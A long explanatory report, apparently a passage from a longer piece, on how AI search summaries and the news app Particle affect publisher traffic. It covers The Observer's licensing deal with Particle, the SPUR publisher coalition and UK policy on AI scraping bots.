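The publisher also learns something from each visit, such as which articles persuade people to register. Above all, visits can become a habit. The paper pays nothing to reach a reader who opens its site every Sunday, but to reach a stranger it must advertise or depend on another company to show its work.

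### What people do after seeing a summary

Most of the evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing at the top of many American search results in 2024. The best-known figures are in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew, an American research organisation, tracked what 900 US adults did after each visit to a Google results page in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

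This is a correlation, and the kinds of search that produce summaries could explain part of it. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone searching for the date of the next full moon wants a single fact, while someone who types "Observer" probably wants a website and will click through to it regardless of what Google shows above the link.

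Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same data with statistical controls for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary was present. They said they could not claim the summaries caused the difference, because searches of the same length and form can still have different purposes.

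A Google spokesperson rejected Pew's findings, telling MediaPost that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed query-set" and that Google had not seen significant drops in overall web traffic. Two weeks later Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier. Reid said that people were searching more, and that slightly more of their clicks were "quality clicks", after which they didn't quickly return to Google. Reid added that some sites were losing visits while others, such as forums and podcasts, were gaining them. Reid gave no figures, although Google has the data to settle the question.

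### The experiment

An experiment in early 2026 avoided the main weakness of Pew's study. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a Chrome extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another group, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

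In the revised results, reported by PPC Land, people clicked through to websites 0.62 times per search when the extension hid Google's overview and 0.37 times when they could see it, a fall of about 40%. The share of searches with no click to a website rose from 54% to 73%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups behaved alike, as they should have if the overviews caused the difference. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that the effect also reversed when the researchers switched the groups. Radsch is a strong critic of Google, but these results are good evidence that AI summaries reduce visits.

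The 40% applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 41% of the total. Across all searches, the overviews removed about 0.10 clicks per search from an average that would otherwise have been about 0.63, or roughly one click in six. (These click rates are much higher than Pew's, partly because Pew counted only the next page a person opened.)

The experiment also tested Reid's claim about quality. People who reached a website stayed about as long and went back to Google about as often whether or not they had seen an overview. They also did not search more when overviews were available. So the overviews did not just remove low-value visits. But two weeks is too short to rule out a gradual rise in searching, and Google's claim of stable traffic covers the whole world.

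In Google searches that showed an AI overview, links inside the overview produced only about 7% of clicks, according to Radsch. Particle always puts its overview above the articles. On Google, clicks fell only when the overview was at the very top of the page, but Google chooses the position, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways.

The experiment covered searches of every kind on desktop computers in the United States, and probably few of them were about news. The strongest argument for summaries is that someone who notices a newspaper's name in one may become a reader months later, and the experiment couldn't test that.

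Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found a smaller effect by comparing about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the main German- and French-speaking countries until 2025. By the end of 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles had fallen about 5% relative to the German and French ones. Around 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if all the lost visits were American, the fall there would be 12% to 14%, fairly close to the experiment's one click in six.

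### What publishers have seen

Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 publishers' sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to figures in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026). The figures came from Chartbeat, which measures web traffic for publishers. Sites with weather forecasts, television listings and horoscopes were more likely to lose visits, probably because a summary can completely replace that content.

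Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reported Chartbeat figures showing that search visits fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones. ChatGPT and other chatbots sent publishers less than 1% of their page views, far too few to make up for the lost search visits.

The declines continued in 2026. In November, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) reported losses at one large American publisher. *NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) found that only ten of the 50 biggest English-language news sites gained visits in October.

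None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. If overviews remove about one click in six, they would explain only around half of a 33% fall, although the effect may be larger on phones, which the experiment didn't cover. Changes to Google's ranking and a quieter year for elections could explain some of the rest. Fewer search visits also don't necessarily mean fewer readers. Total page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because more people went directly to the sites. Email, apps and messaging supplied a growing share of news sites' traffic.

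The Observer's site was new, so it had few search visits to lose, but it also could not rely on Google to bring it new readers, as older sites had done for 20 years. An app like Particle could do that instead, if its users go on to visit publishers' sites.

### What Particle has said about clicks

Particle said in 2024 that people testing the app before its launch clicked through to publishers. It gave no figures and warned that a general audience might behave differently.

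The warning was sensible, because people who volunteer to test a news app are likely to be unusually interested in news. Beykpour told Twipe in March 2025 that Particle was aimed at two groups, "news junkies" who want every detail and people who only want the short version. The first group may well open several articles under an overview. The second group uses Particle to avoid doing that, and would probably be the larger one if the app reached a general audience.

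Neither Particle nor any of its partners seems to have published a later click-through rate. When Twipe asked how the app was doing, Beykpour mentioned growth and positive comments but gave no numbers. News Machines described Particle as a way for publishers to increase engagement, also without giving numbers. Particle would have good reason to publish an impressive rate, since it is trying to sign up more publishers. But start-ups often keep such figures private, and a rate from a small app might not mean much.

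Google's figures are not a direct substitute for data on Particle. Someone who searches Google for the care-home scandal already wants to know about it and might have clicked on The Observer if there had been no summary. Many Particle users would never have come across the investigation otherwise, so even a low click-through rate could bring The Observer some extra visits. Particle also lets users ask for a notification whenever a particular journalist publishes something, which Google's summaries do not. Beykpour said that tapping the notification takes users directly to the journalist's website.

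### Reading the whole article in the app

Clicks may be the wrong thing to count for most Observer articles in Particle, because people read them in the app without visiting The Observer's site, and any habit they form is of opening Particle.

Agarwal and Sen argue that licence fees may offset lost advertising income, but not the loss of subscriptions, audience data and a direct relationship with readers. They were writing about Google, which is much harder for a publisher to leave than Particle, but their distinction applies to both.

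In 2019 the Japanese news app SmartNews began paying 30 American publishers for articles in its own fast-loading format, based on how many pages people read in the app. Digiday's *‘There’s clarity around what you’ll make’* reported annual payments from high five figures to over six figures in dollars. Publishers could also sell ads beside their articles and keep all the money, or use the space to promote their newsletters. They could count their readers with their own tools instead of relying on SmartNews.

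One participating publisher said its audience in SmartNews was growing by 5% to 10% a month. Even at 5%, that audience would grow by about 80% in a year, but Digiday did not report whether any of those people started visiting the publisher's own site. An executive at a publisher that stayed out thought joining would endorse a "shady business practice". A participant suspected that SmartNews wanted to move publishers into its app permanently and would give less prominence to those that refused.

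Apple News+, which launched the same year, divided half of its subscription revenue among publishers according to how much people read each one. These services had far more users than Particle is likely to have, yet large publishers are still working out how to earn money this way. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Non-website audience is focus of revenue growth for new Business Insider CEO* that Business Insider was only about to start making money from readers outside its website.

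### When the deal would pay for itself

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people read a million Observer articles a year inside Particle, which pays a flat fee of £50,000. An average visit to The Observer's own site earns 3p from advertising. One visit in 1,000 also leads to a subscription that brings in £120 in its first year after discounts, which adds 12p and makes the average visit worth 15p. Particle also introduces 4,000 people to the newspaper, and each visits its site ten times during the year. Those 40,000 visits are worth £6,000.

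The Observer therefore gains £56,000, but it loses 15p whenever someone reads an article in Particle that they would otherwise have read on its site.

| Share of Particle reads that replace a visit | Visits lost | Income lost | Result for The Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | £15,000 | £41,000 gain |
| 30% | 300,000 | £45,000 | £11,000 gain |
| 50% | 500,000 | £75,000 | £19,000 loss |
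| 80% | 800,000 | £120,000 | £64,000 loss |

The Observer breaks even on the deal if about 37% of reads on Particle replace a visit to its site. If the site earned only its 3p a visit from advertising, the paper could not lose money on the deal, because even a million lost visits would cost it £30,000, less than the fee. Reading articles on Particle is a risk for the paper because it plans to rely on subscriptions.

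The risk would grow as people read more articles in Particle. If they read three million and the number of new readers also tripled, but the fee stayed at £50,000, the break-even point would fall to about 15%. A fee that rose with the number of articles read would avoid this.

The Observer knows the fee and can work out the value of a visit from its own accounts. Particle can tell it how many people read its articles in the app. But the paper would most need to know what share of those reads replace a visit, which can't be worked out from the number of readers. The share is zero for an American who had never heard of the paper, but it could be close to 100% for a British reader who visits the site every week. If a full-price subscriber cancelled because Particle was enough, the £144 lost would equal 960 lost visits in the example.

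The Observer could test whether Particle reduces visits to its own site by keeping a random half of its articles out of Particle's feed for six months and comparing how many people read each half on the site. If the articles in the feed had fewer visits, the difference would be a fair estimate of the visits lost to people reading within Particle. The test would need hundreds of articles, since one hit like the *Salt Path* investigation could otherwise skew the result. It would also miss people who discover The Observer in Particle and later visit the site for something else, so the paper would have to ask new subscribers where they first came across it.

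## Particle, The Observer and British publishers since the deal

In February 2026, four months after the Observer deal, Particle first tried charging readers, with an optional subscription called Particle+ that costs $2.99 a month or $29.99 a year. Subscribers can describe in their own words how they want the news summarised, choose a voice for the audio feed, ask the chatbot private questions and do unlimited crosswords.

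The company released an Android app at about the same time. Powered by AI's *Particle’s AI news app listens to podcasts for interesting clips* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, gives the only recent figures for Particle's audience. Before the Android release, 55% of weekly users were outside the United States. India was the largest market after the United States, with 15%, so Britain's share was smaller than that.

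Particle would not share figures for user activity or say how many people paid. Ten thousand annual subscribers would bring in about $300,000 before the app stores took their commission, which is little for a company that has to pay engineers, AI suppliers and about ten publishers. The TechCrunch report mentions neither new investment nor The Observer. The length of the contract is secret, so it is unclear whether the app still carries Observer articles.

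### How Podcast Clips works

Particle introduced Podcast Clips just before the Android release. If a podcast discusses a story, the story's page includes the relevant extract, and the reader can play it or read a transcript that highlights each word as the speaker says it.

Suppose a politics podcast covers six subjects on Monday evening and spends four minutes on the care-home scandal. Software from ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, first transcribes the episode. An embedding model then turns the text into lists of numbers, as engineers usually do when grouping news articles. (Particle has confirmed this method only for podcasts.)

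Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the principle. Say the care-home story is (8, 1, 4), the four minutes about it are (7, 4, 4), and a later passage about a football manager is (1, 8, 4). A common measure of closeness, cosine similarity, multiplies two lists position by position, adds up the results and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. (A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 9 for all three.)

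- Care-home passage: (8 × 7 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 4) / 81 = 76/81, or about 0.94.
- Football passage: (8 × 1 + 1 × 8 + 4 × 4) / 81 = 32/81, or about 0.40.

With a threshold of 0.8, the software would attach the first passage to the story and ignore the second. Particle has not disclosed its measure or threshold. Beykpour told TechCrunch that one podcast might cover 10 or 20 stories, so the software also has to decide where each clip starts and ends. It also uses AI for this, and Particle keeps part of the method secret.

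A clip is a recording of what someone said, so it can't contain a hallucination in the way an overview can, but it can still mislead. If the presenter says "Some people think the homes have closed, but they haven't" and the clip ends at the comma, listeners hear the false claim without the correction. A high similarity score shows only that a passage is about the story, not that the speaker has the facts right.

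The feature could matter to The Observer because its owner, Tortoise, became known for its podcasts. A clip might introduce Particle's users to a Tortoise series, or they might hear the best 45 seconds and feel no need to hear the rest. The companies said their 2025 agreement covered summaries and full articles, so it may not apply to podcasts.

### Radar and the sale of data

Particle also built pages for individual people. The page for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, collects his podcast appearances in a feed. In late August 2026, Particle launched a search engine called Radar.

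Particle describes Radar on Product Hunt as a search engine for more than 130,000 podcasts, with about 20,000 new episodes a day. If an average episode lasts half an hour, the software transcribes about 10,000 hours of speech daily. Radar launched on Product Hunt on 31 August and ranked ninth that day, according to the tracking site hunted.space.

People can search Radar on the web. AI agents can search the same transcripts through an API or MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, according to WorldPing's *Radar makes podcasts searchable — and usable by AI agents*, a summary of TechCrunch's report on the launch. If someone asked an agent what podcast hosts think of the care-home scandal, it could retrieve the relevant passages without opening Particle's news app.

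Exa, which sells web search to AI developers, lists Particle's transcripts in its documentation as a source that agents can query. Each result is a passage with the speaker's name and the time in the recording. Exa recommends the service for research and brand monitoring. Public APIs, a directory for programmers, also lists alerts and a tool that tracks which companies advertise on which podcasts. That tool would be useful to an advertising agency but has little to do with keeping up with the news.

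Particle therefore seems to be adding a data business to its news app, with no sign that it is giving up the app. The economics are attractive because Particle needs transcripts for Podcast Clips anyway, and one company monitoring its brand might pay as much as hundreds of people paying $2.99 a month. Particle has not published revenue for the app or the data business, so it is impossible to tell which matters more to it.

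Radar covers podcasts, not newspaper articles. If Particle wanted to offer Observer articles to other companies' agents, it would probably need a new licence, because a contract for a news app would not normally let it resell the text. The Observer would also have good reason to ask for more money, because its investigations could be very valuable for that use. Particle does not appear to have said whether it pays the podcasters whose words it now supplies to agents.

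### The Observer in 2026

At the end of 2025, Richard Furness, The Observer's joint chief executive, told Press Gazette that the paper was growing and had momentum, and that 2026 would be its first full year with both print and digital editions under its new owner. He also called the work a "multi-year project". Three months later the company offered voluntary redundancy to all 140 employees. The offer suggests that income was not growing fast enough to pay for the existing staff, though the paper may still have been gaining readers.

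The Observer has not published a subscriber total. A single subscription covers both Tortoise and The Observer, and print subscribers also get digital access, the company told MediaCat. The Media Leader reported that new subscribers could pay £1 for their first month. Any future total that counted everyone with digital access could therefore include print readers who have never opened the app and people who will leave when the trial ends.

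Tortoise had little money to spare before it bought The Observer. According to The Guardian's *Tortoise Media reduces losses after cutting spending and staff* (2024), the company lost £3.8 million before tax in 2023 on turnover of £6 million. If its original business kept losing money at that rate, the losses would equal about three-quarters of the promised investment in The Observer, which averages £5 million a year. But the loss had been falling, and The Observer's print edition made money before shared costs, so the combined company may be doing better than this.

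About 35,000 full-price digital subscribers would pay £5 million a year. The Observer would need that many to replace the investment when it runs out, even if serving them cost nothing. That is about a third of Tortoise's target of 100,000, so it isn't absurd, but there is no public evidence of how close the company is. Particle's fee, probably well below $1 million a year, could pay for a few reporters but would not cover a shortfall of this size.

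The Observer also uses AI itself. MediaCat's headline quotes the company as saying it built its technology in six months with AI, which helps explain how a small team managed it. The closest thing the paper has to a public licensing policy is still Jack Riley's remark that it was open to partnerships but would not give its work away. No second AI licence has come to light. The Observer's clearest step on licensing in 2026 was to join other publishers in SPUR.

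### SPUR and its standard

SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) is a non-profit coalition of publishers that want common rules for how AI companies use journalism. The Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News founded it in February 2026. Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, had called for a "NATO for news" in 2025 (Tobitt, 2026, *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping*).

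SPUR had 36 members, including trade bodies, by June and more than 80 in over 20 countries by October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. The Observer joined in October with the New York Times, The Economist, The Atlantic and more than 35 others. A British network of 120 independent and very local publishers joined at the same time, which gives them some representation in talks with AI companies, as Granger (2026) noted in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*. Press Gazette, the source of much of the reporting on SPUR, became an associate member. Owen (2026) reported in *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* that the Daily Mail's owner joined the board in November.

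SPUR's first product is a standard format in which AI companies can report what they do with an article. Granger (2026) explained in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard* that the format is needed because publishers have struggled to find out if, when or how AI services use their work. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* lists the five kinds of event in the draft published in June. For each event, the AI company would tell the publisher what happened, when, and to which article. Particle has not announced that it will use the format, but its app shows how the events would work in practice.

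| Event | What it would record if Particle used the Observer's care-home investigation |
|---|---|
| Retrieved | The software fetches the article |
| Grounded | The model uses it as evidence for the overview |
| Cited | The app names and links to it below the overview |
| Displayed | A reader sees some of its text |
| Engaged | The reader taps the link or spends time on the text |

The Observer would learn much more from these reports than from a flat fee. Suppose the model used an investigation in an overview that was viewed 40,000 times, but only 600 people opened the article. The paper would learn that most readers saw only the summary, and it could ask for a payment that reflected this. It would still not know how many of the 600 would have visited its site without Particle.

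The last event, engagement, would be the most useful to a newspaper that wants subscribers. Stanciuc's description of the version launched in October covers only the other four, so engagement may have been dropped during the summer's public consultation.

The standard works only if AI companies agree to send the reports, and it does not oblige OpenAI or Google to do so. Microsoft attended a consultation event, and TollBit, the payment platform that Particle has worked with, plans to adopt the format. David Buttle, a co-founder of SPUR, told Digiday that some members were also testing their own sites' defences by attacking them as a scraper would. They plan to publish their findings.

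Particle may be easier to persuade. At least four of its partners now belong to SPUR: The Observer, The Atlantic, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. Particle is small and needs their articles, so it would find it hard to refuse if all four made the reports a condition of renewal.

### Bargaining alone or together

SPUR does not negotiate prices. Its *Frequently asked questions* states that SPUR is not a collective licensing organisation and that members keep full control of their commercial relationships. The Observer can therefore keep its contract with Particle, and the New York Times can keep its contract with Amazon.

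Reach made a deal with Google on its own. In October 2026 the two companies announced that Google would pay for "enhanced content rights" to Reach's British and Irish news and test experimental AI features with it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*, an article drafted with AI and edited by a person, noted that the companies gave no price, contract length or list of features. They also did not say whether the payment depends on use. Reach already had a deal with Amazon, so it now has income from two large buyers, while SPUR is still trying to get companies to adopt its first standard.

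Some invented figures show why publishers might still do better by negotiating together. Suppose an AI service would be worth £10 million more with articles from either The Observer or a rival, and £12 million more with articles from both. The two papers cover much the same news, so once the service has one, the other adds only £2 million. Assume that a publisher gets half of the value its articles would add.

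If the papers refuse to sign separately, they can bargain over the full £12 million and get £3 million each. If both negotiate separately, the service can play them off against each other, so each bargains over the £2 million it adds and gets £1 million. But if only one signs, it can get £5 million, half of the £10 million, and the other gets nothing.

| | Rival holds out for a joint deal | Rival signs separately |
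|---|---|---|
| **The Observer holds out** | £3 million each | Observer nothing, rival £5 million |
| **The Observer signs separately** | Observer £5 million, rival nothing | £1 million each |

The Observer earns more by signing separately, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both sign and each ends up with £1 million, although they could have had £3 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gets worse as the group grows, because any one of 80 publishers can sign separately.

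The result depends on the papers being substitutes. If The Observer had something no other paper could supply, it could bargain alone over the full value of that material, and sharing the proceeds equally with others might leave it worse off. Publishers with a huge archive, a large local network or a very famous name therefore have the best case for going alone. The Observer has investigations of its own, but rivals can repeat the findings within hours, and it doesn't own its old archive.

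Separate deals are also faster. A publisher that needs money this year can't wait for 80 organisations to agree on a data format, let alone for AI companies to accept it. A fully joint approach may also break competition law if competing publishers fix prices together, which is probably one reason SPUR stays out of pricing.

Supporters of joint action think separate deals have left publishers weak. In a June 2026 speech, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, Sulzberger called the profession too quiet, too passive and too fragmented. In the Columbia Journalism Review, a non-executive director of Guardian Media Group, which is a founder of SPUR, unsurprisingly welcomed rivals as different as the Telegraph and the Guardian joining forces.

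Alessandro De Zanche, a former News UK executive, told Digiday that publishers' earlier alliances in online advertising had not given them real bargaining power, which is the sceptics' argument against SPUR. But he thought SPUR might do better because it deals with permission (who may use journalism and on what terms) rather than price. That seems right up to a point. Publishers can agree on what AI companies should report without any of them giving up a sale, but the agreement would come under real strain if members had to turn down money to enforce it.

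Many publishers are doing both. In November Matt Murray, executive editor of the Washington Post, announced that the paper was joining SPUR and said that solo deals with tech companies "have not helped the industry". Minutes earlier he had defended the Post's own agreement, according to a report excerpted by White (2026) in *Washington Post Joins Spur and Nears Breakeven*. A publisher can reasonably take the best deal on offer while trying to improve the terms of the next one.

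The Observer is in a similar position. It could probably negotiate with Particle on fairly equal terms, since Particle wanted a British newspaper and could not easily have signed a dozen. The paper would have far less influence over Google or OpenAI, where a common standard could help it more than another confidential contract.

### What publishers want from the government

Publishers need to know which company operates a bot before they can charge it for content. The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would require bots that visit British websites to declare their operator, the operator's contact details and why the content is being collected. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced it in June 2026 with the help of the News Media Association, a trade body. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without the government's support.

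In October the heads or editors of eight national newspapers therefore asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, listed the Guardian, The Sun, The Times and the Financial Times among them, but not The Observer. The editors of the Daily Record and the Express, both Reach titles, signed within days of Reach's deal with Google.

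The bill would help The Observer decide which bots to block and which operators to send a price list. It could also affect Particle, which presumably uses software to read the pages of British outlets it has no contract with. Particle would have to identify that software, and Sky News or The Independent could then block it or ask Particle to take out a licence. A company that already hides its bots might ignore the rule, particularly if it is based abroad, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on enforcement.

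Google's bots are easy to identify, but publishers that block them would lose search traffic they depend on. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct in that market. In January 2026 it proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI Overviews while still appearing in ordinary search results. The rule would not apply to Particle, but it would give publishers more bargaining power with Google, because they could refuse one use without giving up the other.

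The government's copyright plans mostly concern AI training. In December 2024 it proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but backed away from it after publishers, musicians and other rights holders objected. The Observer's agreement with Particle probably doesn't cover training, so it depends much less on the outcome of those plans.
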